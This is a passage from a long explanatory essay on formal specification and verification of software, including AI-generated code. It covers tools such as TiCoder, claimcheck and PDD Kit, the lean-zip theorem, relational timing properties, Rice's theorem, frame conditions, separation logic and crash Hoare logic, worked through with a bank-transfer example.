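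Fakhoury and colleagues tried this on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. In each of three small tasks, participants had to pick the one correct program from an initial set of five. They succeeded 40 per cent of the time without TiCoder and 84 per cent with its yes-or-no questions. They also reported much less mental effort with TiCoder. The effect is large, but it comes from a few people working on very short functions. Part of it may also be due to TiCoder removing one or two wrong programs before the participants chose.

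Another version of the tool asked users to type in the right output themselves. They succeeded 64 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than without TiCoder. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. When the tool asked whether [1,2,4,6] should give 0, everyone correctly said yes. Of those who had to supply the answer, half wrote 3. A wrong answer makes the tool discard the correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues add that people who readily confirmed the right answer might not have noticed a wrong one.

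TiCoder is good at finding ambiguities on which the candidate programs disagree, but much weaker when they all misinterpret the request in the same way. If every candidate for `transfer` treats the bank's 30 pounds as 30 pence, no test will separate them, so nothing prompts TiCoder to ask about the unit. Examples also help little when nobody can tell by looking whether an output is right, as in much data analysis.

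Yuan and colleagues have users check a description of the whole program instead. Their tool translates the code into structured English, using mostly fixed rules, and highlights lines that may not match the request. On two benchmarks, this raised the share of correct programs from 29–73 per cent to 65–94 per cent, depending on the test. The description can reveal a choice that a handful of examples would miss. It is less useful for errors in library calls, because users need to know the library to recognise them.

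### Translating the specification back into English

A user who cannot read a specification written as a formula needs a translation. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses two language models to provide one. The first model receives only the specification and describes it in plain English. The second compares that description with the original request and reports any difference in meaning. The first model does not receive the request because a request such as "sort a list" might lead it to describe the specification as being about sorting even if it is not.

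One of their examples is a request to remove the front element of an array `a` and return the rest as `c`. The specification, in Dafny, has this postcondition:

```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

A range in Dafny excludes its end point, so this specification keeps every element except the last. For the array [7,8,9], it requires [7,8] instead of the requested [8,9]. Dafny accepts a program that removes the wrong element because that program meets the specification. The English description says that `c` contains all elements except the last one, and comparing it with the request exposes the error.

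Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. About a third of the statements were correct ones that they had reworded without changing the meaning, so a model could not score well just by detecting edits. In the Dafny part, all 182 faulty pairs passed verification. Claimcheck caught 94.5 per cent of them and wrongly disputed about 8 per cent of the correct pairs. Its success rates on faulty and correct pairs averaged 93.1 per cent, compared with 84.0 per cent for a single model that was given the request and the specification together. That model reached 88.9 per cent when it was also given claimcheck's list of harmless rewordings and typical errors.

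It is less clear how much the translation step will matter as models improve. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model in the comparison, did about as well without it. Most of the gain over the better-informed single model came from fewer false alarms. In Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4 per cent of the faulty statements, while the single model caught 95.9 per cent. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also warns that translating back is not always a reliable test of whether the original translation was right. The benchmark may also be easier than real work, because it contains only short statements and its errors were planted deliberately.

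A bigger limitation is that claimcheck compares the specification with the request, which may be ambiguous. If the request is "remove duplicates" and the specification keeps one copy of each number, the English description fits the request, so the tool would probably approve it. A user who wanted [1,3,4] wouldn't be warned. It therefore makes sense to show users the description too, since they may notice that it isn't what they meant.

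### Agreeing the intent before the code exists

Software often involves several people, who may want different things. *PDD Kit* (November 2026), a prototype for proof-driven development (PDD), has a team agree on what it wants before an AI agent writes the code. GitHub Next, a research group at the software platform GitHub, developed it with Microsoft Research.

An AI planning tool reads the existing code and asks the team the questions a careful reviewer would ask. It records their answers in a plain-language document, which two reviewers must approve. A rule such as "Only admin accounts get admin tokens" then becomes a postcondition in Verus, and Verus checks the agent's code against it. Tests cover the parts the team has to take on trust, such as an outside cryptography library. If the specification contradicts itself, the team is asked how to resolve the contradiction.

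It helps to involve people at this stage because, according to GitHub Next, a model that writes its own specification tends to produce statements that are easy to prove and rule out almost nothing. The group calls this "vibe verification". The team's approved document provides an independent standard for checking the specification.

The discussion can reveal disagreements that a single user's answers would not. One engineer may assume that a suspended administrator still counts as an administrator, while another assumes the opposite. But the team and the AI can still miss the same case, and everyone may share a false belief about the world. The reviewers could also approve a correct document and miss a mistake in its translation into Verus, so a check like claimcheck's would be useful. GitHub Next says its diagram of how the kit would change people's working time is illustrative rather than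 measured, and it is too early to tell whether teams that use the kit write better specifications.

### Does formalising only move the problem?

Lahiri accepts that only the user can say whether a specification is right. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026) considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof. A sceptic could conclude that formalising only moves the problem from errors in the code to errors in the specification. *The Specification Spectrum* goes further, arguing that a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer than the program and harder to write.

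Lahiri argues that a specification can be useful without being complete. A team can begin with tests for the points a model is most likely to misread. Where mistakes would be serious, it can add conditions that the program checks as it runs, or a full specification for a verifier. In one study that Lahiri cites, partial specifications in the form of postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the bugs in a collection of real bugs from large Java projects.

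A specification can also be much shorter than the code, because it leaves out how the program works. The two rules for sorting (right order, same items) are the same for a program of ten lines or a thousand. A bank can state in one line, for an entire payment system, that transfers never change the total amount of money. A short specification is easier to read, and people can try it on examples before any program exists. Someone who asks whether Lahiri's postcondition allows [1,1,3,4] as the result for [1,2,3,2,4] will quickly find the gap. More systematic measures of a specification's quality build on the same idea.

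This reply is convincing when the task is easy to describe and hard to carry out. It is much weaker when the description contains as much detail as the program. The specification of `transfer` has five lines and the function has two. For "remove duplicates", a Python specification that also fixes the order could be

```
result == [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
```

and the right-hand side of this is already a program. Tax rules and benefit rules are similar on a larger scale, because they consist of hundreds of special cases with no shorter summary. Checking such a specification may take as long as checking the code.

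Trying out examples fails when people don't know the right answer. In the TiCoder study, half of the programmers who had to supply the answer for a list of four numbers got it wrong. Few people could say offhand what a program that estimates financial risk should return.

Examples can also fail to reveal a mistake in the domain knowledge, because the people who judge them may share the false belief. If asked whether reverse thrust should stay locked while the left shock absorber was uncompressed, the A320's designers would probably have said yes, since that reading normally means the aircraft is still in the air. To get a different answer, someone would have had to describe a pilot trying to brake while the aircraft rolled down a wet runway on its right wheels.

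## What specification languages can and cannot express

Once a team has decided what it wants, someone has to state it in a formal language. Contracts like the one for `transfer` describe a single function call. Other languages can describe a system's behaviour over months, the layout of a message, or almost any relation that mathematics can define. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) names three families of logic that matter most for programs: temporal logic, which describes behaviour over time; separation logic, which tracks the parts of memory that code may use; and the higher-order logic of proof assistants such as Lean.

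### Contracts and temporal logic

A contract, which combines a precondition and a postcondition, suits code that takes an input, returns a result and stops. A class invariant extends the idea to functions that share data by adding a condition, such as "no balance is negative", that all of them must preserve. According to Lahiri, one well-chosen class invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for single functions.

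Lahiri also asks what a postcondition would mean for an event handler, which is code that responds to events such as incoming messages. A bank's payment server runs for months and nobody wants it to finish, so most of what the bank wants from it concerns the order of events. Temporal logic has two operators for this: $\Box$ means "at every moment from now on" and $\Diamond$ means "now or at some later moment". TLA+, a specification language by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, is built on them. Suppose that Alice and Bob pay only each other, that $a$ and $b$ are their balances, and that $T$ is their total at the start. The bank might want both of these:

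$$\Box\,(a + b = T)$$

$$\Box\,(\text{requested}(p) \Rightarrow \Diamond\,(\text{paid}(p) \lor \text{refused}(p)))$$

The two-line `transfer` function violates the first formula, although it meets its contract. Between the two lines, 30 pence have left Alice's account but not yet reached Bob's. A program that added up the bank's money at that moment would find 30 pence missing. The contract cannot rule this out, because it compares only the start of the call with the end.

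The second formula requires the server to eventually make or refuse every requested payment $p$. No test can show that a server violates it, because the answer might still come after an hour of silence. Engineers usually want something stricter, such as an answer within ten seconds, and a timed test can catch violations of that requirement.

People mostly use TLA+ to describe a system's design rather than its code. A proof about the design can reveal a flaw before anyone writes the program, but it doesn't show whether the program follows the design.

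### Higher-order logic

Lean's logic can express both contracts and temporal formulas. A run of a system is a function $s$ from moments to states, so $\Box P$ abbreviates "for every $n$, $P$ holds of $s(n)$". Users can define any other mathematical concept in the same way.

ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) has an example from Zstandard, a compression format. The decoder moves through a table of numbered states. Each state stands for one symbol, and it also gives a number of bits to read and a baseline to add to them. The sum is the number of the next state. The published standard contains three sample tables, which make good unit tests. In Lean, the blogger could state what must hold of every table that the program builds. The strongest of the four properties is

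$$\forall s\;\; \forall x < 2^k\;\; \exists!\, i:\;\; \text{symbol}(i) = s \;\land\; \text{base}(i) \le x < \text{base}(i) + 2^{\text{bits}(i)}$$

Here $2^k$ is the number of states, $s$ is any symbol in use and $\exists!$ means "there is exactly one". The formula means that for every symbol and every possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads to that next state. In a table of 16 states, the symbol B might have five states, which lead to states 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15 respectively. These ranges don't overlap, and they leave no gaps, so any symbol can follow B.

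The blogger found that several language models could prove all four properties in about 20 minutes, although they had to rewrite the code that builds the table to make the proof easier.

### Programs as specifications

A simple program can also serve as a specification. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, suggests that a user and an AI system write a slow version that is obviously correct. The AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two always agree:

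$$\forall x:\; \text{fast}(x) = \text{slow}(x)$$

A specification can be a slow version of the program, whose output the fast version must match on every input. This extends the comparison that matklad recommends for testing. Programmers who dislike logic can read such a specification, but it fixes every detail of the output, including those that nobody cares about. If the slow version of "remove duplicates" keeps the numbers in their original order, the fast version must too, even if the user would accept any order. The fast version must also reproduce any bugs in the slow one.

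A domain-specific language covers one kind of task, and a tool generates the program from the specification. In the language 3D, which describes the layout of binary messages, one option in a TCP message (TCP carries most internet traffic) looks like this:

```
typedef struct _MAX_SEG_SIZE {
  UINT8 Length;
  UINT16BE MaxSegSize;
} MAX_SEG_SIZE;
```

The option has a one-byte length and then a two-byte number, with the most significant byte first (`BE` stands for "big-endian"). A tool called EverParse generates C parsing code from the full description and proves that the code has no memory errors and accepts exactly the messages that fit the description.

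A mistake in the description would carry over into the verified code. If the programmer forgot the letters `BE`, the code would read the two bytes in the wrong order and interpret a size of 1,460 as 46,085. This example also accepts any value of `Length`, although the TCP standard requires 4. 3D can express that rule as `UINT8 Length { Length == 4 }`, but the programmer has to remember to add it.

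*3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) used AI agents to write 3D descriptions from the documents that define internet standards. A solver generated test messages, and Wireshark, a network traffic analyser, served as the oracle. The agents used GPT-4, a 2023 model, and produced descriptions of 20 formats. Experts had already described seven of these by hand, and comparing the two versions revealed errors in three of the experts' descriptions. In two other cases, the agents' version agreed with Wireshark but omitted a required constraint.

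Because 3D is so small, the solver can take two descriptions and search for a message that one accepts and the other rejects. Such questions are usually intractable for a general programming language. The small size also limits what 3D can express: it can describe which messages are valid, but not what a server should do with them.

### The lean-zip theorem

zlib is a C library that compresses data in countless programs. In early 2026 Claude converted it to Lean with little human guidance, and the result is called lean-zip. Its main theorem is

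$$\forall\, d, \ell:\quad |d| < 2^{30} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, \ell)) = \text{ok}\; d$$

Here $d$ is any sequence of bytes, $|d|$ is its length, and $\ell$ is the compression level, which trades speed against size. The limit of $2^{30}$ bytes is 1 GiB. The theorem means that if someone compresses $d$ at any level and decompresses the result, the decompressor reports success and returns exactly $d$.

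The size limit comes from the AI's proof, not from the zlib format. De Moura explains that it bounds the "fuel", a step allowance used in the proof, and that a human engineer would probably have removed it. A later version, in slides from Lean (2026), lets the caller choose a maximum output size and covers all data up to that size.

The theorem does not require the compressor to compress anything. This pair of functions satisfies it:

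```
compress(d, level) = d
decompress(b)      = ok b
```

*Lean 4 Codec Proofs*, a web page of small examples, includes a pair of this kind and proves that it returns the original.

A specification cannot usefully require a lossless compressor to shorten every file, because no program could do so. There are $2^n$ files of $n$ bits but only $2^n - 1$ shorter ones, so if every $n$-bit file shrank, at least two would compress to the same file, and the decompressor could recover only one of them. A specification could instead limit how much the output may grow in the worst case. How much typical files shrink depends on which files people have, so it has to be measured.

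The theorem also holds for a compressor that reverses the order of the bytes and a decompressor that reverses them back. Other zlib programs could not read the compressor's output, and the decompressor could not read ordinary zlib files. The theorem still holds because it covers only files that the decompressor's own compressor made.

To exclude such a pair, a specification needs to define the published format. Let $F(b, d)$ mean that the bytes $b$ are a valid zlib encoding of the data $d$. Then the two functions should satisfy

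$$F(\text{compress}(d, \ell),\, d)$$

$$F(b, d) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{decompress}(b) = \text{ok}\; d$$

Substituting $b = \text{compress}(d, \ell)$ into the second line gives the original theorem without the size limit. The new pair is stronger because it also covers files produced by other programs. It does not specify what happens to corrupted files, which would need a third line.

Someone has to write $F$ by reading the standard. Senjak (2018) did this in Coq for Deflate, the compression method inside zlib. He tested the formal version of the standard and proved that decompression reverses compression. Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* describes cases the standard leaves open, which Nayuki found while writing a decompressor from the document alone. Whoever writes a formal definition has to decide each of these cases.

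EverParse proves a stronger round-trip property. If its parser reads the value $v$ from the bytes $b$, then writing $v$ out again gives exactly $b$. This rule would be wrong for zlib, because different compression levels turn the same data into different valid files.

This theorem is not the only evidence for lean-zip. The Lean version passed zlib's existing test suite, which a compressor and decompressor that only reversed bytes would have failed. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes) reports that the project's proofs also cover Deflate, Huffman coding and a checksum, though the faults it describes were outside the scope of all these proofs. But *Why Lean?* (de Moura, 2026) presents the main theorem under the heading "AI Proved It Correct", which claims more than the theorem states.

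### Secrets and running time

Suppose the bank's login code has the postcondition `result == (guess == password)`. One way to meet it is to compare the guess with the password letter by letter and stop at the first difference. A password of eight lower-case letters has $26^8$ possibilities, about 209 billion. But an attacker who can measure exactly how long the comparison takes can try all 26 first letters, keep the one that took longest to fail, and go on to the second letter. This takes at most $26 \times 8 = 208$ guesses.

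No single run reveals the leak. A rejection after three comparisons is harmless if every rejection takes three. The code leaks because two wrong guesses can take different times, so the specification has to compare two runs. For a guess $g$ and any two passwords $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$\text{result}(g, p_1) = \text{result}(g, p_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{steps}(g, p_1) = \text{steps}(g, p_2)$$

An attacker may learn whether a guess was right, but must learn nothing more from the number of steps the program takes. Statements like this are called relational because they compare runs of a program. An ordinary contract cannot express them, since it connects only the start and end of a single run. A common remedy is to put two copies of the program side by side, with separate variables, and prove a contract about the pair.

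de Moura gives a similar example from encryption, where no branch and no memory access may depend on the secret key. Code that breaks this rule can pass every ordinary test. A proof can catch it, provided that the model of the program records branches and memory addresses. Processors can also leak timing in ways that such a model leaves out.

The formula above counts steps, which Lean's logic has no built-in way to do. Two functions are equal in that logic if they return the same result for every input. The login check that stops early, one that always compares all eight letters, and one that first counts to a billion are therefore the same function. Whatever is true of one is true of the others, so no theorem about the function itself can establish that it is fast or does not leak a secret.

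Reasoning about running time requires a cost model, which describes the program as a series of operations and assigns each a value, such as one unit per comparison. A claim like "sorting $n$ items takes at most $5n \log_2 n$ comparisons" is then an ordinary theorem. Memory use needs a similar model. How well the theorem predicts real running times depends on how closely the assigned values reflect the time each operation takes on the machine.

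None of the four properties proved about the Zstandard decoder concerned speed, and the decoder ran ten times slower than the standard command-line program. Lean changes an array in place when nothing else refers to it. According to ImperialViolet, a minor edit that keeps a second reference to the array can make the program much slower without changing its results.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

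Even a precisely stated property may be impossible to check automatically for every program. By Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on what a program computes and some programs have it while others don't.

The specification of `transfer` shows why. Imagine a tool that could always tell whether a program meets this specification and finishes. Take any program `Q` that leaves the balances alone, and put it in front of the transfer:

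```
run Q
transfer(from, to, amount)
```

The combined program is correct exactly when `Q` finishes, because the money never moves if `Q` runs forever. The tool's answer would therefore reveal whether `Q` finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the tool cannot exist. The tool would still be impossible if the specification did not require the program to finish. If a faulty transfer replaces the second line, the combined program meets this weaker specification exactly when `Q` runs forever.

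The theorem shows that no single procedure works for all programs. People can still prove a particular program correct, as the short manual proof of `transfer` shows. The theorem also doesn't affect proof checkers, which only check the steps of a finished proof. Because of this limit, practical tools give up some generality. Z3 sometimes returns "unknown" or runs out of time, and Verus rejects some correct loops until the programmer supplies an invariant. 3D avoids most of the difficulty by restricting what people can write.

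Some true statements have no proof. If Lean's logic is consistent, a program that searches for a contradiction in it will run forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, nobody can prove within that logic that the program will run forever. Ordinary software seldom depends on such statements.

### Do real programs have specifications?

The best-known attack on formal verification concerns what people can practically write and read. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that verification was bound to fail. They said that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing its proof, simplifying it and using it elsewhere, but that nobody would read a 20,000-line proof about a program. This objection is weaker now that proof checkers can check every line, but the objection about specifications has held up better.

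A sorting algorithm has a short specification that stays the same for decades, but De Millo and colleagues wrote that the specifications of real systems are "long and complex and peculiar". Their extreme example was the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for uphill work and another for downhill. They thought such specifications were often about as large as the systems themselves and changed daily or even hourly. They also cited an estimate that over half the code in real systems consists of user interfaces and error messages, which they considered unverifiable by definition.

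Writing in 2026, Keles largely agrees with them about user interfaces. He compares a database to a car's engine, which has a precise job, and a user interface to the seat, which has no formula. People can specify parts of an interface, for example that every button has a label or that one click always leads back to the start. A program could satisfy many such rules and still be confusing, and nobody can prove that it is easy to use, because "easy to use" has no agreed definition.

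*Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (November 1979) collected readers' replies. Joshua Turner, who worked at an insurance company, argued that a specification a computer can read is itself a program and contains the usual errors, so a verifier can show only that two versions of the same thing agree. De Millo and colleagues added that if people can write the specification more reliably than the program, they might as well run the specification.

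For some software, the specification can be a simple program that is easy to trust but too slow to use. A proof can then show that a faster program, such as a search algorithm, gives the same results. A payroll program with 3,000 rates has no simpler version. Writing it twice could still expose mistakes, but only if the two versions are independent, as De Millo and colleagues insisted. An AI system that writes both can repeat the same misreading in each, as it can with code and tests.

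W. D. Maurer, who taught verification at George Washington University, conceded in the *Comments* that nobody can prove what users want. He expected verified programs to have bugs of a particular kind, such as sending out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had specified that they shouldn't. But he rejected the claim that a large proof cannot be the sum of small ones. If a program consists of a main part and $n$ subroutines, each with its own contract, $n + 1$ separate proofs are enough. He also compared some of the paper's arguments with an old misuse of Turing's result, the claim that it is futile to try to verify any program because no method works for all programs. Maurer offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000, and admitted that this was not worth the money.

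In his reply, Lamport wrote that a program is like a mathematical conjecture until someone demonstrates that it is correct. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he complained that the paper had offered a false choice between sensible engineering with no verification and a completely unrealistic kind of verification that only the most naive supporters of verification wanted.

Between these extremes, people can prove chosen properties and leave the rest to tests and human judgement. Keles wants them to name the properties they verified instead of speaking of "verified software". The proofs of security properties for 123 libraries follow this approach. De Millo and colleagues replied to their critics that anyone who claims an imperfect proof is valuable must show evidence, and that in 1979 there was no evidence that such proofs beat casual testing. The work on the 123 libraries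 provides evidence of this kind, since it uncovered hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed.

The railway's payroll could benefit in the same way. Nobody can shorten its list of 3,000 rates, but a single line can require that exactly one rate applies to every shift:

$$\forall\, \text{shift}\;\; \exists!\, \text{rate}:\; \text{applies}(\text{rate}, \text{shift})$$

A proof of this would rule out shifts with no rate or two rates. Another line could compare two runs and require that a longer shift never pays less than a shorter one of the same kind. Both properties would still hold if someone had typed the wrong amount for uphill work, so a person would have to check the figures against the pay agreement.

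## Specifying side effects

A side effect is anything a piece of code changes or triggers besides the value it returns. `transfer` returns nothing, so all of its work consists of side effects, and its specification covers only the two balances it is supposed to change. If Carol is a third customer, this version meets the specification on every permitted input:

```
transfer(from, to, amount):
    balance[from] := balance[from] - amount
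    balance[to]   := balance[to] + amount
    if carol != from and carol != to:
        balance[carol] := 0
```

A proof misses the theft just as the unit test did. The bank can add a postcondition that rules it out:

```
ensures forall x :: x != from && x != to ==>
          balance[x] == old(balance[x])
```

This is a frame condition, a statement of what a piece of code leaves unchanged. It covers only balances, so a version that changed Carol's address or raised Bob's overdraft limit would still pass. The bank would need another line for every other kind of data it keeps.

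### The frame problem

The difficulty first came up in artificial intelligence. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in logic so that a computer could prove a plan would work. In one of their examples, a person looks up a telephone number and dials it. They could not prove that a conversation would follow, because nothing in their description implied that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number. They had to add that assumption separately. With $n$ actions and $m$ facts that might change, they might need $mn$ such statements, so a program with 50 functions and 200 variables could need 10,000.

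*The Frame Problem Today* (McCarthy, 1987) defines the frame problem as how to avoid listing everything an action does not change. *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) examines the problem in the contracts of program procedures. People who ask for software rarely notice it because they assume that whatever they leave out of a request will stay the same, but this does not follow in logic.

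### Modifies clauses

Dafny supplies a default of this kind. A method, which is Dafny's name for a piece of code that may have side effects, must list the existing objects it may change, and Dafny treats everything else as off limits. If each account is an object with its own balance, the contract becomes:

```
method Transfer(from: Account, to: Account, amount: int)
  requires from != to
  requires 0 <= amount <= from.balance
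  modifies from, to
  ensures  from.balance == old(from.balance) - amount
  ensures  to.balance == old(to.balance) + amount
```

Dafny checks at every assignment that the code writes to a listed object or to one that the method has created. At every call, it checks that the called method may change only objects that the caller may change. The calling code can therefore rely on all existing objects outside the called method's list being unchanged. The version that empties Carol's account fails verification at the line that writes to that account.

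How much a modifies clause protects depends on how the program stores its data. If all balances are in one array, the clause has to name the whole array, which permits changes to every balance in it. The bank then still needs the `forall` line to protect Carol. With separate account objects, Carol is safe, but the method could change Alice's address if the account object contains that too. Dafny can also limit the permission to a single field:

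```
  modifies from`balance, to`balance
```

The specification of a method that pays a company's whole staff can't list each account in advance. Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg developed a logic in which a frame condition can refer to a set of objects, such as all the staff accounts. The program keeps track of this set only for the proof. Their frame conditions also cover which objects the code reads and creates. Reads matter because a fact like "the staff accounts hold £50,000 in total" depends on many objects. To conclude that the fact is still true after a call, a verifier must show that the call changed none of them.

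### Two names for one account

This reasoning can fail if two names refer to the same piece of data, which programmers call aliasing. Suppose someone deletes the condition `from != to`, and Alice, who has 100 pence, transfers 30 to herself. The first postcondition requires her balance to be 70 and the second requires it to be 130, so no program can satisfy both.

The two-line function leaves her with 100, because it subtracts 30 and then adds 30 to the result. That is probably what the bank wants, but it violates both postconditions. Another version might read both balances first and then write the new ones:

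```
a := balance[from]
b := balance[to]
balance[from] := a - amount
balance[to]   := b + amount
```

When the two accounts are different, this version does the same as the original. When Alice pays herself, the last line overwrites 70 with 130, so she gains 30 pence each time. The precondition `from != to` prevents this by making the calling code responsible for passing different accounts, and a verifier rejects any call unless it can prove that they are different.

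Aliasing also makes frame conditions harder to use. If a program has a variable `savings` and calls `Transfer(a, b, 30)`, the savings account is unchanged only if it is neither `a` nor `b`. A verifier needs $100 \times 99 / 2 = 4{,}950$ inequalities, one for each pair, to establish that 100 variables all refer to different accounts.

### Separation logic

Separation logic builds the absence of aliasing into its notation. John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed it around 2000, and Reynolds, in *Separation Logic*, a survey from 2002, sets out the basic rules. The formula $x \mapsto 3$ means that $x$ is the address of a memory cell containing 3. The formula $P * Q$ means that memory divides into two parts with no cell in common, and that $P$ is true of one part and $Q$ of the other. If $a$ and $b$ are the addresses of Alice's and Bob's balances, a transfer of 30 has this specification:

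$$\{a \mapsto 100 * b \mapsto 20\}\;\; \text{transfer}(a, b, 30)\;\; \{a \mapsto 70 * b \mapsto 50\}$$

The precondition can be true only if $a$ and $b$ are different, since no cell can be in both parts. It also limits which cells the code may use, because a triple in separation logic is false if the code could use a cell that the precondition does not describe, unless the code created that cell. The version that empties Carol's account therefore violates this specification, although Carol does not appear in it.

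To reason about the rest of memory, people use the frame rule:

$$\frac{\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}}{\{P * R\}\; C\; \{Q * R\}}$$

If we have proved the triple above the line, we can conclude the one below it. For example, if $R$ is $c \mapsto 500$, where $c$ is the address of Carol's balance, we can conclude, without proving anything new about `transfer`, that Carol still has 500 after Alice pays Bob.

The rule would be wrong with an ordinary "and" in place of the star. Reynolds gives the example of a command that stores 4 at address $x$ while the cell at address $y$ contains 3. If $x$ and $y$ are the same address, the cell at $y$ contains 4 afterwards, but the rule with "and" would imply that it still contains 3. The star prevents this error by excluding the case where the two addresses are the same.

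The frame rule has the side condition that $C$ must not assign to any variable that occurs in $R$. This condition is needed because the star separates only memory cells, not the variables that hold their addresses. If the code runs `c := a`, Carol's cell still contains 500, but $c$ now holds the address of Alice's balance, so $c \mapsto 500$ is no longer true.

A later article, also called *Separation Logic* (O'Hearn, 2019), explains that the rule's name is a homage to the frame problem. The rule lets people verify a function by considering only the memory it uses, however large the surrounding program is. By 2019, Facebook's Infer, an automatic tool based on this logic, was catching thousands of bugs a month before the code went into use. Infer looks for particular kinds of error, which is much easier than proving that a program does what it should.

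Full proofs in separation logic need many more annotations. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, show a 16-line C function that adds an item to the end of a linked list and needs 34 lines of helper annotations for the verifier VeriFast. They asked language models to annotate 303 C functions, and VeriFast accepted 31.4 per cent of the results. About 94 per cent of the errors came from poor knowledge of this kind of verifier, such as its syntax and its rules about memory, rather than from faulty logic in general. The best model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, so current models would probably do better. More worryingly, the models changed the intended behaviour in about 8 per cent of the preconditions and postconditions, so anyone who lets a model add annotations should check that the contract has not changed.

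### Crashes between debit and credit

Now suppose the balances are stored on disk and the power fails just after the debit. Alice has 70 and Bob still has 20, so 30 pence have disappeared. The Hoare triple for `transfer` is still true, because it covers only runs that finish.

*Certifying a File System Using Crash Hoare Logic* (Chajed, Chen and colleagues, 2017) extends Hoare's notation to handle crashes. Besides a precondition and a postcondition, each procedure has a crash condition, which describes every state the disk may be in if the machine stops partway through. The logic also covers the recovery procedure that runs after a restart. Chajed and colleagues used it to build FSCQ, the first file system with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification even when the computer crashes.

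They had to model how disks really behave. To save time, a disk may delay writes and carry them out in a different order. Crash Hoare logic therefore describes each block of the disk by its latest value and a set of earlier values, any of which may be there after a crash. A command called `sync` forces the disk to finish its pending writes, which empties the set. If Alice's and Bob's balances are in different blocks and `transfer` writes both without a `sync`, a crash can leave four results:

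| Alice | Bob | Total | Writes that reached the disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 120 | Neither |
| 70 | 20 | 90 | Debit only |
| 100 | 50 | 150 | Credit only |
| 70 | 50 | 120 | Both |

In the third case the bank has created 30 pence, even though the debit comes first in the code. A `sync` between the two writes would rule out that case but not the second. Many file systems, including FSCQ, solve the problem with a write-ahead log:

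1. Write both new balances, 70 and 50, to a separate area of the disk.
2. Write a commit record, which marks the log as complete.
3. Copy the balances from the log to their proper places.

After a crash, the recovery procedure looks for the commit record. If it finds one, it repeats the third step. Otherwise it clears the log. Recovery may also crash and start again, so the log has to contain the new balances rather than an instruction such as "subtract 30", which would take the money twice if repeated. The program must also make sure the log is on the disk before it writes the commit record. Leaving out such a step is a typical bug in file systems, and it causes trouble only if a crash comes at the wrong moment.

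With the log in place, the bank can require that after any crash and completed recovery, the disk satisfies

$$(a \mapsto 100 * b \mapsto 20)\;\lor\;(a \mapsto 70 * b \mapsto 50)$$

Chajed and colleagues had to write a crash condition for every internal procedure, but most were simple. Above the log, the condition is usually just that a transaction is in progress. The proof assumes that a disk writes each block completely or not at all. It can't guarantee that recovery finishes, because the machine might keep crashing.

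### Concurrent transfers

Separation logic has a rule for two pieces of code that run at the same time:

$$\frac{\{P_1\}\; C_1\; \{Q_1\} \qquad \{P_2\}\; C_2\; \{Q_2\}}{\{P_1 * P_2\}\;\; C_1 \parallel C_2\;\; \{Q_1 * Q_2\}}$$

If Alice pays Bob while Carol pays Dave, the four balances are in different cells, so the two proofs combine into one. If Alice pays Bob and Carol at the same moment, one payment can overwrite the other. The rule gives no guarantee in this case, because Alice's balance would have to be on both sides of the star, which makes the combined precondition false.

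Programmers usually use locks to let only one transfer at a time use an account, but the specification has to change as well. Suppose Alice has 100 pence and two parts of the program each try to pay out 60. Both check her balance and find 100, which satisfies the precondition. The first payment leaves 40, so the second overdraws the account. The function must therefore check the balance itself while it holds the lock, and it must be able to reject the payment.

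The original postcondition also stops being reliable. If two payments of 30 overlap, Alice's balance may be 100 when the first call begins and 40 when it returns, although that call took only 30. A workable specification describes the change at the single moment the transfer takes effect, instead of comparing the balances at the start and end of the call.

Locks can cause deadlock. If one transfer locks Alice's account and waits for Bob's, while another locks Bob's and waits for Alice's, both wait forever, which partial correctness permits. The usual remedy is to lock accounts in a fixed order, for example by account number.

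### Messages that cannot be recalled

A program can use a log to restore a balance after a crash, but it can't take back a text message telling Bob he has received 30 pence. To specify such effects, people add to the program's state a trace, which is a list of everything the program has sent to the outside world. The frame condition `trace == old(trace)` then forbids a function from sending any messages. This rules out a version of `transfer` that sends customers' balances to an outside server, if the model of the program records network traffic.

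If the bank wants a message sent for each payment, it has to decide what should happen in a crash. A program that sends the message before committing the payment may tell Bob about money he never gets. A program that commits first may crash before sending the message, and after restarting it may have no way to determine whether the message went out. It can then send the message again and risk a duplicate, or not send it and risk Bob hearing nothing. A duplicate text message is harmless, but a duplicate instruction to another bank could pay out the money twice unless that bank can recognise the repeat. A specification that always requires exactly one message may be impossible to meet.

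### A proved core in an unproved shell

Another approach is to keep side effects out of the proof. The programmer divides the software into a core of pure functions, which return a result and have no side effects, and a shell that deals with files, networks and screens. The core can still describe changes by taking the old state as an input and returning a new one.

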